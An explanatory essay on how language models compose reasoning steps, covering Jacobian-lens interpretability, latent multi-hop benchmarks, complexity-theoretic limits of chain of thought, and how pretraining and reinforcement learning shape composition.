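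### A common format for intermediate results

The link from Texas to Austin could be a connection that no other circuit can use. Circuits would combine much more flexibly if they wrote their results in a format that many others could read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for such a format in several of Anthropic's Claude models. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared "workspace" that many specialised processes can read.

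Their method, the Jacobian lens, gives every token in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream at each layer. A push along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" at some point from there on. To find these directions, the researchers first calculate a matrix for each layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The derivative measures how a small change there would alter the final layer at the same position or a later one, and E denotes the average over positions and a thousand prompts. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that normally turns the final layer into token scores gives one direction per token. Because of the averaging, the direction for "spider" reflects a readiness to say the word regardless of the current text's topic.

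One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 questions with a known unspoken step, using a randomly chosen replacement of the same type. The answer changed to fit the replacement on 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5, and on 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

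Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model represents the spider before it works out the number of legs. If the "spider" direction simply contained some of the answer "8", so that swapping in "ant" brought some of "6" with it, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The lens directions also seem to matter more than the model's other representations of the same concept. The researchers built a second representation of each intermediate concept by averaging the model's activity over various prompts that imply it. Only 10–15% of its variance lay along a small set of lens directions, but swapping that part changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest changed it on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers held the relevant lens directions fixed.

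These experiments change one step in one question. To test whether several circuits can use the same result, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model different questions about the same subject, such as France's capital, language and continent. They replaced "France" with "China" in the same way each time, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and number words, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101 trials. It worked most often for countries and least often for number words.

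The model uses a shared format, but it is unclear how widely. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present along its lens direction. The model may represent number words in a shared format that the lens misses, or it may handle them without one. The lens has directions only for single tokens, so it could easily miss concepts that take several words to express.

Much of what the model does bypasses this format. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" along the lens directions, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares such automatic processing to the brain circuits that adjust our posture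 without our noticing.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at every position across a range of layers. Removing them across the widest range reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but changed most next-token predictions in ordinary text far less. For most tokens, the model seems either to need no intermediate result or to pass it on in some other way.

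### When the second step comes too late

Even with a shared format, a circuit can't use a result that appears after it has run. Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Suppose a model arrives at "Texas" in layer 30, but the components that supply state capitals are in layers 15 to 25. The model can't combine the two facts, even though it has both stored, because those components won't run again until the next token.

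Measuring how often models succeed at such chains is surprisingly hard. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model can answer "the United States" without working out the year, either because the actress and the country often occur in the same texts or because the United States is a good guess. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have occurred together in the training data.

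A stricter way to rule out shortcuts is to invent the facts. For *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts and then asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were made up, but they could succeed when one was a real fact they already knew. The successes can't come from memorised answers, so they are strong evidence that models can take two steps internally. The failures show that a model can store two facts without being able to chain them, possibly because brief extra training doesn't store the facts in layers where the model can use one to look up the other.

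More recent models do better with real facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, wrote questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) The models had to answer immediately, without writing any steps. Greenblatt chose facts that were unlikely to occur together and made sure that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The results were:

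| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On questions with four steps, every model scored at or near chance. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4, so newer models did not always do better. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain because its hidden reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt had to get it to answer immediately and count any response with visible reasoning as wrong. He put the chance that undetected reasoning had greatly inflated its scores at slightly under 10%.

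Missing knowledge doesn't explain the failures, since Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly. If chaining two facts were no harder than recalling them separately, it would have answered about 99% of the two-step questions correctly, but it scored below Opus 4's 31%. When it could reason in writing first, it answered 96.8% of the whole set correctly.

Another of Greenblatt's comparisons fits the idea that results arrive too late. He asked models to add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died, and Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these sums right. When he asked instead for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, which requires one more lookup, Opus 4.5 got 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro got 89% and 36%. Opus 4.5 can evidently give the sum as an answer much more often than it can use the sum in another step.

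The voting mechanism behind arithmetic may contribute to this. In Llama3-8B, neurons throughout the second half of the network add votes, so the correct sum may not stand out clearly until near the end, when few layers are left in which to look up an element. This would explain the drop if Opus 4.5 adds in a similar way, but nobody has shown that it does.

Chaining facts is much easier when they are in the prompt. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables with every fact it might need, so that each step only required finding a matching entry. He also repeated the question and tables several times. Opus 4.5 then answered all the two-step and three-step questions correctly, and more than 75% of those with four steps. An induction head does similar matching. The difficulty therefore seems to lie mainly in retrieving one stored fact after another, and less in passing results from one step to the next.

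The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro in the table above come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without this filler, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 60% to 46% on two-step questions and from 34% to 18% on three-step questions. The filler can't extend the longest possible chain of steps, because each added token passes through the same number of layers and information still can't move back to earlier layers. But it gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel. The model might use them for several attempts at the same recall, although Greenblatt's results don't establish this.

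### Do deeper layers add steps?

If each layer could build on the one before, a model with a hundred layers should have no trouble chaining four facts. But Csordás, Manning and Potts found that the second half of the layers in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 contributes much less than the first, which suggests that models don't use their depth this efficiently. Perhaps the late layers mostly refine a prediction that earlier layers have nearly completed. In that case, adding more layers would make the prediction more accurate without letting the model chain more facts.

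Gurnee and colleagues found a case in which late layers do build on earlier results. They gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The first intermediate result, 21, reached the top of the lens's ranking about 71% of the way through the layers. The second, 42, reached the top about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, did so only in the final layers. Patching experiments confirmed that the model performs the steps at these depths.

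The two findings concern different models, but both could be true of the same one. Most tokens in ordinary text don't require a chain of dependent steps, so late layers could contribute little on average and still be essential for the few that do. Also, the answer in the arithmetic example appears only at the very end, so there is hardly any room for another step.

The number of steps that fit into a pass probably depends on what each step involves. In Gemma-2-9B, the typical heads for the four stages of the logic problem are all between layers 19 and 30. If recalling a fact took as few layers as moving information between positions, models would easily answer four-step questions. They fail at these questions, which suggests that each recall takes up many more layers, or that the circuits for the later facts are often too early in the network.

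## How steps combine across many tokens

A model that can't fit four recalls into one forward pass can write down the result of the first. The new token enters the next pass at the bottom layer, so every circuit can use it and results no longer arrive too late. Each pass has the same depth and weights. The second premise therefore has to hold across passes as well as within them. Many repetitions of a shallow computation, each reading what earlier ones wrote, must be able to do something that a single one cannot. Theorists have proved a lot about when this is true.

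### Three classes of problem

Complexity theory groups problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the input length n. Three of these groups matter here.

TC0 contains the problems that very shallow circuits can solve. Each gate in the circuit computes "and", "or", "not" or "majority" (whether more than half of its inputs are 1). The number of gates may grow as a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³, but the longest path through them can't exceed a fixed length, however long the input is. Multiplying two long numbers is in TC0 because most of the steps can be done in parallel.

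L contains the problems that a computer can solve with very little working memory. The computer can reread the input any number of times, but its memory grows only in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input. For an input of a million symbols, a counter that can point to any one of them takes 20 bits, and the computer has room for a few such counters.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as working out the output of a large logic circuit gate by gate.

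Every problem in TC0 is also in L, and every problem in L is also in P. Most theorists believe that the three classes differ, but nobody has proved it. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists even the question of whether TC0 equals P as open.

### What longer chains add

Two papers established most of what we know about how a chain of thought changes the picture: Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Together with earlier work on single passes, they give the following results for a transformer whose number of layers does not grow with n:

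| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

Log n steps add little because a circuit can check all the texts the model could write in parallel. Suppose a model writes ten tokens, each a 0 or a 1, so there are only 1,024 possible texts. For each one, the circuit checks whether the model would have written each token after the ones before it. Only one text passes every check, and the circuit returns that text's answer. The checks don't depend on one another, so the circuit is hardly deeper than one for a single pass. This is manageable for log₂ n steps, which give n possible texts, but not for n steps, which give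 2ⁿ.

For longer chains, Li and colleagues show that a transformer can imitate any logic circuit by writing the output of one gate at each step. An attention head fetches the next gate's two inputs from earlier in the text, an MLP layer computes "and", "or" or "not", and the model writes the result. Each step is very simple, but the model feeds each written value back into its bottom layer, so the imitated circuit can be as deep as the chain is long.

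These results depend on idealised models. The first two rows of the table assume that numerical precision grows with log n, which is just enough to record a position in the text. (For the second row, Merrill and Sabharwal had shown only that the problems lie within L, and Li and colleagues tightened this to TC0 for numbers without an exponent.) Real models have fixed precision. BF16, a common 16-bit format, can't represent the number 257, so a model using it can't spread its attention exactly evenly over 257 tokens. With fixed precision and rounding after every operation, a single pass falls into AC0, a smaller class without majority gates. AC0 circuits can't tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of 1s.

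For their constructions in the last two rows, Merrill and Sabharwal also assume that each head divides its attention equally among the positions that match best, that a position cannot attend to itself, and that a layer can select part of its input before normalising it. Li and colleagues use fixed precision but allow different weights for each input length, which yields a slightly larger class than P. Kolaitis and Sengupta also list a 2026 result by Jiang and colleagues that a transformer with softmax attention, the kind in real models, can imitate any computer program if its chain has no length limit.

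Because nobody has proved that TC0 and P differ, the table does not prove that a single pass is weaker than a long chain. If they are equal, a wide enough model could solve any problem in P in a single pass. Without assuming that they differ, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that transformers can solve more problems with about n^1.01 steps than with about n, and that the same holds for longer chains. They derive this from a classical theorem that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. The proof shows that problems requiring the extra steps exist but doesn't identify any familiar ones.

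*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites proofs that multiplication, finding a median and telling odd from even each require a number of steps at least proportional to n. These proofs apply to models in which each head attends to only one position.

### Five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the second. Each move rearranges all five, and the model has to say where the ball is after n moves. The first three moves might be:

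| Current position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position after move 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Position after move 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Position after move 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

A model that writes down the ball's position after each move produces "1, 4, 1". On each pass it only has to find the next move in the prompt and look up one number. A thousand moves take a thousand passes, and the last pass is hardly more difficult than the first. However, a single mistake would probably make the final answer wrong.

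Within one pass, the model runs out of layers if it follows the ball through too many moves one at a time. It could combine neighbouring moves instead. Moves 1 and 2 together amount to a single rearrangement that takes the second cup to position 4. At the same time, the model can combine moves 3 and 4, moves 5 and 6, and so on, then combine the pairs into fours and the fours into eights. Each round halves the number of rearrangements, so 1,000 moves take ten rounds and a million take twenty. The number of layers is fixed, so this method must eventually fail too as the number of moves grows.

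A cleverer method probably doesn't exist. Li and colleagues ask a slightly different question, whether all five cups end up where they started. Barrington proved in 1986 that this is as hard as any problem in NC1, a class that contains TC0. Locating one cup is no easier, because in his proof the moves either cancel out or displace every cup. If NC1 is larger than TC0, as theorists widely believe, no fixed number of layers is enough for every n. With four cups or fewer, the problem is in TC0.

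The same limit applies to following a chain of links. Suppose a prompt lists pairs such as "A leads to F" and "F leads to C" in random order, and the pairs form two separate chains. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that, under the same conjecture, a model with a fixed number of layers can't always find the end of the chain that contains a given item unless it writes intermediate steps.

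The theorem doesn't explain the everyday failures of large models. If combining two moves took three layers, a model with 99 layers could do 33 rounds of combining, enough for more than eight billion moves, which is far more than any prompt contains. If such a model loses track after 20 moves, the more likely reason is that training never produced circuits that combine the moves in pairs.

### Teaching small models to write their steps

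Li and colleagues tested how well the theory predicts what transformers learn. They trained small models from scratch on four problems:

- adding a list of numbers and giving the remainder after division by 7 (or, in a second version, by 2)
- combining a series of rearrangements of five items, as with the cups
- squaring a number again and again, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime
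- finding the output of a logic circuit

The first problem is in TC0. Theorists conjecture that the other three require many steps in sequence. In the third, for example, starting from 3 with the prime 7 gives 2, then 4, then 2 again. Cryptographers rely on there being no way to reach a distant term in such a series much faster than by computing each term in turn.

Some models learned to give only the answer, while others learned to write every intermediate result first. The second group also received much more information about how to solve the problem, so comparing only these two groups would be unfair. A third group was therefore trained to predict the same intermediate results at positions within the prompt, where the model could not read them back as text.

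Only the models with a chain did well on the rearrangements. Without one, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five positions. With a chain, even a single-layer model could do the repeated squaring perfectly. The chain also helped a lot on the logic circuits, especially in shallow models. Shallow models in the third group did well at adding lists of moderate length, though the chain still helped with long ones. These results fit the theory, and the third group's results suggest that the benefit comes from reading the steps back and not just from having seen them in training.

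The researchers designed the chains by hand and trained the models on up to 64 million examples. The experiment shows that a shallow network can learn to carry out a procedure if somebody supplies the steps, but a language model usually has to find suitable steps itself.

### Universality is cheap

Models much simpler than transformers can also combine steps across many tokens. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves that even linear models, which choose each token by taking weighted sums of the tokens before it, can approximate any function that a computer can compute efficiently, as long as their training data include the intermediate steps.

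For example, suppose a model has to write 1 if exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1, and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of a and b with a single cut-off gets all four cases right, but the model can do it in three steps, each using only a weighted sum and at most one cut-off. It first writes whether at least one input is 1 (a + b > 0.5), then whether both are (a + b > 1.5), and then subtracts the second result from the first.

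This seems to support the argument, since it is a clear case of simple parts doing together what none can do alone. But such proofs establish little about language models. If nearly any next-token predictor is universal with the right weights and training data, universality doesn't show whether a particular model reasons. Malach concluded that much of the power of language models may come from predicting one token after another, and less from their architecture.

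The theorems about limits are more informative about trained models than the positive theorems are. Training can't take a model beyond what its architecture allows, so if the conjectures are true, no trained model can track five cups through an unlimited number of moves in a single pass. The positive theorems only rule out the objection that shallow parts could never add up to a deep computation.

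### When training data link only nearby facts

The theorems also don't explain why writing steps often helps with questions well within reach of a single pass, such as those that chain two facts. *Why Think Step by Step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) suggests a reason unrelated to depth, which is that most texts cover a small cluster of closely related things. A biography may say that Tesla died at 86, and a chemistry book that radon has atomic number 86, but hardly any text connects Tesla with radon.

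Suppose A influences B and B influences C, and the training data contain many examples of A with B and of B with C, but none of A with C. A model that has to predict C directly from A has little to go on except how common each value of C is overall. If it goes through B, it can use relationships that it has learned well:

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) × P(B | A)

Here P(C | A) is the probability of C given A, and the sum runs over all possible values of B. Prystawski and colleagues proved that, for a simple chain of variables, going through the intermediate variables reduces the error. They then trained language models on samples from larger networks of variables, with only some of the variables in each sample. Intermediate steps helped only when the samples consisted of variables that directly influenced one another. Training on such samples and then reasoning step by step also took far less data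 than training on all the variables together.

This is more relevant to the argument than a proof of universality, because it concerns what models learn from a realistic kind of data. Each prediction is local in the sense of the first premise, and the chain reaches a conclusion that no training example contained. However, the variables were artificial, and real text is less tidy. Some documents mention Dallas and Austin together, which is presumably how Claude 3.5 Haiku learned a shortcut between them.

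### How much one token can carry

The LessWrong author doubted that a chain of thought could support serious reasoning, because each token carries so little information, perhaps ten bits. They compared the process to a row of copies of one person. Each copy hears what the previous one said, thinks for about a second, and repeats it to the next with one word added. They suspected that a general search would need a larger internal state than such a row could maintain.

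One commenter pointed out that people also reason with limited short-term memory. The author guessed that human short-term memory holds much more than ten bits. Other commenters objected to the ten-bit figure because a model doesn't depend only on the latest token. Its attention heads can read the internal states at all earlier positions, which hold far more information than the text does. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most 15.6 bits, while GPT-3's residual stream contains more than a million numbers at each position, counting every layer.

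As the commenters acknowledged, depth limits how far this helps. If a model settles on a plan in layer 10 at one position, heads in layer 11 and above can read the plan at every later position. Their results are then in layer 11 or higher, so only layers above that can build on them. Each further step that relies on internal states has to happen at least one layer higher, until no layers are left. Internal states can pass on a lot of information, but the model can return a result to the bottom layer only by writing a token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore find that the longest computation that bypasses the written text is no longer than one forward pass, however many tokens the model writes.

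For some problems, one token can hold the whole state. The ball under the cups has only five possible positions, so recording its position takes less than three bits. Problems with a larger state need more tokens, which the model can write and reread later. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof for P relies on this. In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each token records only what the machine did in a single step. To find out what is on the tape at the machine's current position, the model adds up all the movements so far, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads what it wrote.

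In principle, the narrow channel doesn't prevent a general search, but it makes the search longer and requires the model to learn how to store its state as text. The author's weaker claim, that squeezing everything through tokens would be "very annoying", may well be right.

Other designs let a result return to the bottom layer without becoming text. In a *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), each pass receives the top layer's vector from the previous pass as well as the new token. Redwood Research calculates that no open-weight model that reasons in natural language can perform more than 17,000 elementary operations in sequence without passing an intermediate result through a token, and that this limit has grown slowly in recent years. Feeding a model's own vectors back a thousand times would make the limit a thousand times larger.

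A less drastic option is to run some layers more than once in each pass. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra can't do much more between tokens than earlier models could. Raschka notes in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* that reusing layers doesn't in itself stop a model from writing out its reasoning, although the model may need fewer written steps.

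### Do models use the steps they write?

A chain of thought could make a difficult computation possible, but the model may not use it that way. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes three findings that raise this doubt.

In 2024, researchers at New York University, including Merrill, found that strings of filler dots could work in place of a readable chain of reasoning. In an earlier test by Wei and colleagues (2022), a model that wrote only dots did no better than one that answered immediately. The results probably differ because Wei's group prompted a model to write dots, while the models in the later study learned to use them in training.

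Dots can't carry an intermediate result, because they are the same whatever the model has computed. A thousand dots written by the model have the same effect as a thousand dots in the prompt, so the whole computation is still a single pass over a longer text and stays within TC0. The extra positions only let the model do more work in parallel, as with the numbers that Greenblatt added to Gemini 3 Pro's prompts. The finding therefore shows that longer output can help without containing any steps, but it doesn't show that dots could replace the chain in a problem like the cups.

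Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University reported in 2025 that a model did no worse on a formal reasoning task when incorrect or irrelevant traces replaced the correct ones. (A trace is the text a model writes before its answer.) Even models trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace and then gave the right answer. Li and colleagues mention related findings from 2022 that examples with wrong reasoning steps still improved a model's answers.

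If an irrelevant trace works as well as a correct one, the answer can't depend on the trace's logic. By the definition of reasoning used here, the text in those cases is not a chain of reasoning, even if it looks like one. The model may be computing the answer internally, or, as Kambhampati thinks, the text may help it retrieve something similar from its training data. But the experiment covered only one formal task. It shows that a trace can help without being valid, but it doesn't show that the logic of a valid trace never contributes to the answer.

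In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley studied the chains of thought that leading open reasoning models wrote for benchmark math questions. Between 30% and 60% of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answer, and removing half the steps hardly reduced performance.

That leaves 40% to 70% of the steps with more than a minimal effect. Some of the other steps may also be more useful than they seem. If a model checks a result that was already right, removing the check changes nothing. If it states a result twice, removing either statement alone may have no effect, just as ablating one component of a circuit may have no effect when another can take over. Still, the finding is good evidence that we can't assume the model needed every step in a chain.

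All three studies predate the models of 2026, and the Quanta essay doesn't mention anyone repeating them on those models. The researchers it quotes accept that negative results, especially from smaller open models, may not apply to the newest systems. Outsiders would find this hard to check because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought, so nobody outside the companies can change one step and see whether the answer changes.

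Removing the chain altogether is easier, and that is what lowered Opus 4.5's scores so much in Greenblatt's tests. Astra also seems to need its chain for some puzzles. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports low scores on sudoku and on KenKen, a similar puzzle with arithmetic, when the model has to answer without written steps. Both puzzles usually require a long series of deductions, each depending on earlier ones.

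## How training produces parts that fit together

The argument's third premise is that training selects mechanisms that fit together. The LessWrong author attributed this selection mostly to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), while a reader predicted that base models would already show it.

The author only half agreed, because base models had seemed bad at sticking to one genre. DeepSeek-V3.1's base model usually changed genre about every 20 tokens, mixing English with Chinese, code and Cyrillic. A large Llama base model changed about every 100 tokens, as if a new document had begun. Models trained with reinforcement learning did this much less. But the author suspected that Meta had joined unrelated web pages in Llama's training data. If so, a model that jumps between subjects is predicting its data well. The reader still expected that a base model's circuits could be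 combined on text like its training data.

The disagreement may partly come from the author's use of "circuit" for a whole forward pass. Pretraining already pushes the components within a pass to fit together. After each batch, the training program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the prediction error. For a weight in an early layer, this calculation includes the effect on every later component that uses the result. In an induction pair, the first head's record that "Aunt" came before "Sally" helps only if a later head searches for it. Once the later head uses the record even slightly, improving either head increases the benefit of improving the other.

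Pretraining does much less to make parts fit together across forward passes than within one. The model predicts the next token of text that people wrote, so it never has to continue from its own steps. In reinforcement learning, it does continue from its own steps, and useful steps become more common. We might therefore expect pretraining to produce composition within a pass and reinforcement learning to improve composition through written steps.

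### Composition from prediction alone

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, trained tiny transformers on facts about 20 made-up entities in two groups of ten. Every ordered pair within a group has a relation, and the second group repeats the first group's pattern with different entities. The training data contain three types of fact:

- single facts, such as "A, r1, B"
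- two-step facts, such as "A, r1, r2, C", where r1 leads from A to B and r2 from B to C
- correspondences, such as "A, f, A′", where A′ has the same role in the second group as A has in the first

The researchers kept 10% of the two-step facts and 10% of the correspondences for testing. Their standard model had one layer, one attention head and vectors of 128 numbers. It first memorised the training data, then answered the unseen two-step questions correctly, and finally found the unseen correspondences, which the researchers consider a form of analogy.

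Two-step accuracy improved steadily with model size, but analogy accuracy did not. Models with vectors of 64 numbers almost never learned analogy, and those with 128 or 256 were more likely to, but learning was harder again at 512. When a model did learn it, the two groups had become aligned in vector space, so that adding the vector for f to the vector for A gave roughly the vector for A′. Two Gemma-2 models showed a similar alignment in their later layers when they solved analogies given in a prompt, although this evidence is mostly correlational.

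A model could pass the two-step test without working out the intermediate entity, because the second relation and the first entity's group almost always identify the answer. Each group has only 90 ordered pairs, and the standard setting draws their relations from 10,000 labels, so the chance that another pair in the same group has the same label is below 1%. The researchers also tried as few as 100 relations, which makes this shortcut much less reliable, and report that two-step accuracy still improved smoothly, so the shortcut probably doesn't fully explain the result.

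In *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, Liu (2025) trained a transformer to predict the last token of sequences generated by an artificial grammar. The grammar expands one symbol into several, expands each of those again, and so on. The model had one layer for each level of the grammar, four attention heads per layer and vectors of 512 numbers. Liu tested it on sequences from the training data, new sequences of the same kind, new combinations of known rules, and sequences in which rule frequencies had changed at some levels.

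The model learned to handle these in stages, with new combinations last. Liu also measured how strongly each layer's attention depended on a token's place in the hierarchy. This "specialization" score rose from about 0.1 to between 0.5 and 0.6 in the first 5,000 training steps, while the model was still memorising. New combinations began to work only after about 15,000 steps, when the average score was falling slightly. Liu thinks it fell because the work was becoming concentrated in the first layer. Most of the specialization came well before new combinations worked, so the timing is weak evidence that specialization causes composition.

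Both studies support the reader's prediction, at least for small models and artificial data. Neither used any reinforcement learning.

### What reinforcement learning adds

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that RLVR mainly makes a base model's existing solutions more likely. One way to test this is to let a model try each problem many times and count the problems it solves at least once. If its chance of success on one attempt is p, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

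1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it within 100 attempts and is almost certain to within 1,000. A trained model that solves it half the time is far more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but has almost no advantage when both models get 1,000. The study found that base models could already write the reasoning that their RLVR-trained versions produced. Training often narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. Six popular RLVR algorithms performed similarly. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did add new patterns of reasoning.

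Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, came to a more favourable conclusion. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a set of invented functions on strings. For example, if f reverses a string and g adds an "x" to the end, then g(f("cat")) is "tacx". Once the model had learned the individual functions, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers.

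Rewarding the model on single functions made it better at those but did not teach it to combine them. Rewarding it on chains of two functions raised its accuracy on chains of three from near zero to 30%, and on chains of four to 15%. It had not trained on chains of either length. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers did not have this effect. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations.

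The two papers' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Reinforcement learning can't reward an attempt that never occurs, so the model must sometimes have combined two functions correctly before this training. To that extent, training only made an existing ability more reliable. But it also let the model solve longer chains that it had almost never solved before. Yuan and colleagues argue that allowing many attempts erases the advantage of reinforcement learning only on tasks that the base model already does fairly well.

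The claim that a solution lies "within" a base model is also unclear without a stated number of attempts. A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so with enough attempts it would in principle write any given solution.

*Composition-RL* (2026) found a similar effect with math problems. It joined pairs of problems so that the second required the answer to the first, trained models on these pairs, and tested them on chains of three. Their average accuracy over eight attempts was much higher than that of models trained on the original, separate problems:

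| Model size (parameters) | Trained on separate problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

Practising skills separately seems to be a poor substitute for practising them together. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate math skills often brought accuracy on each above 69%, but the models still mostly failed at problems that required two of the skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills did not reliably help with combined tasks. For a model to learn to combine skills, then, training has to reward combining them.

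### When reinforcement learning fails to teach composition

Two other studies from 2026 are less favourable to reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve*, each problem was a chain in which the model had to evaluate or invert functions and carry each result into the next part. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, but otherwise brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. *Select and Improve* notes that this is in tension with Yuan's result.

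The difference may come from how hard the tasks were when reinforcement learning started. Yuan's group rewarded chains of two functions, which a pretrained model presumably solves occasionally. If a model solves a chain of three to five parts once in a million attempts, there is almost nothing to reward. This would explain why a few easy examples mattered so much, but neither study tests this explanation directly.

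*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) tested four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on program synthesis, in which a model has to combine basic operations into a program. A handful of fine-tuning examples taught the models to do this, as long as the examples could not be solved by a shortcut. Ten times as many examples with shortcuts failed to teach it. Reinforcement learning preserved the ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations, which contradicts what Yuan's group found with strings.

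The form of a combination also affects how easily a model learns it. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on and used forms of expression they had not seen in training. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable on those with the nesting on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)). This may be because a model writes from left to right and has to choose the first number before working out the rest.

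Pretraining also limits what reinforcement learning can do. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes models learning to merge several basic steps into one. This depended on whether pretraining had already organised the steps into procedures; having seen the individual steps was not enough. A review, *Primitives and Paths* (2026), cites related work by Gandhi and colleagues (2025) on four habits: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. Models without these habits improved less under identical reinforcement learning. Training them first on more text that shows such habits made reinforcement learning much more effective.

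### Learning when to use existing parts

We can test what reinforcement learning contributes more directly by trying to reproduce its effect without it. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built hybrid models to do this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's chains of thought into categories based on the model's internal activity. For each category, they found a vector that makes the base model produce that type of sentence when added to its residual stream. In the hybrid, the base model did the reasoning while a classifier chose only which vector to add at each point.

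The 2026 version of *Base Models Know How to Reason* covers nine pairs of base and reasoning models. The hybrids recovered about 76% of the performance gap between the two when the reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it had learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions (distillation). Reinforcement learning therefore seems mostly to teach a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation seems to add new ones. This agrees with the finding that distillation can introduce new patterns.

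The apparent disagreement between Venhoff's conclusion and Yuan's claim that reinforcement learning teaches new skills is mostly about what counts as a new skill. A model that knows f and g and learns to apply g to the result of f has learned when to use g, which could also be called a new skill. Timing matters for the third premise because separate abilities add up to a longer computation only if the model uses them in a suitable order.

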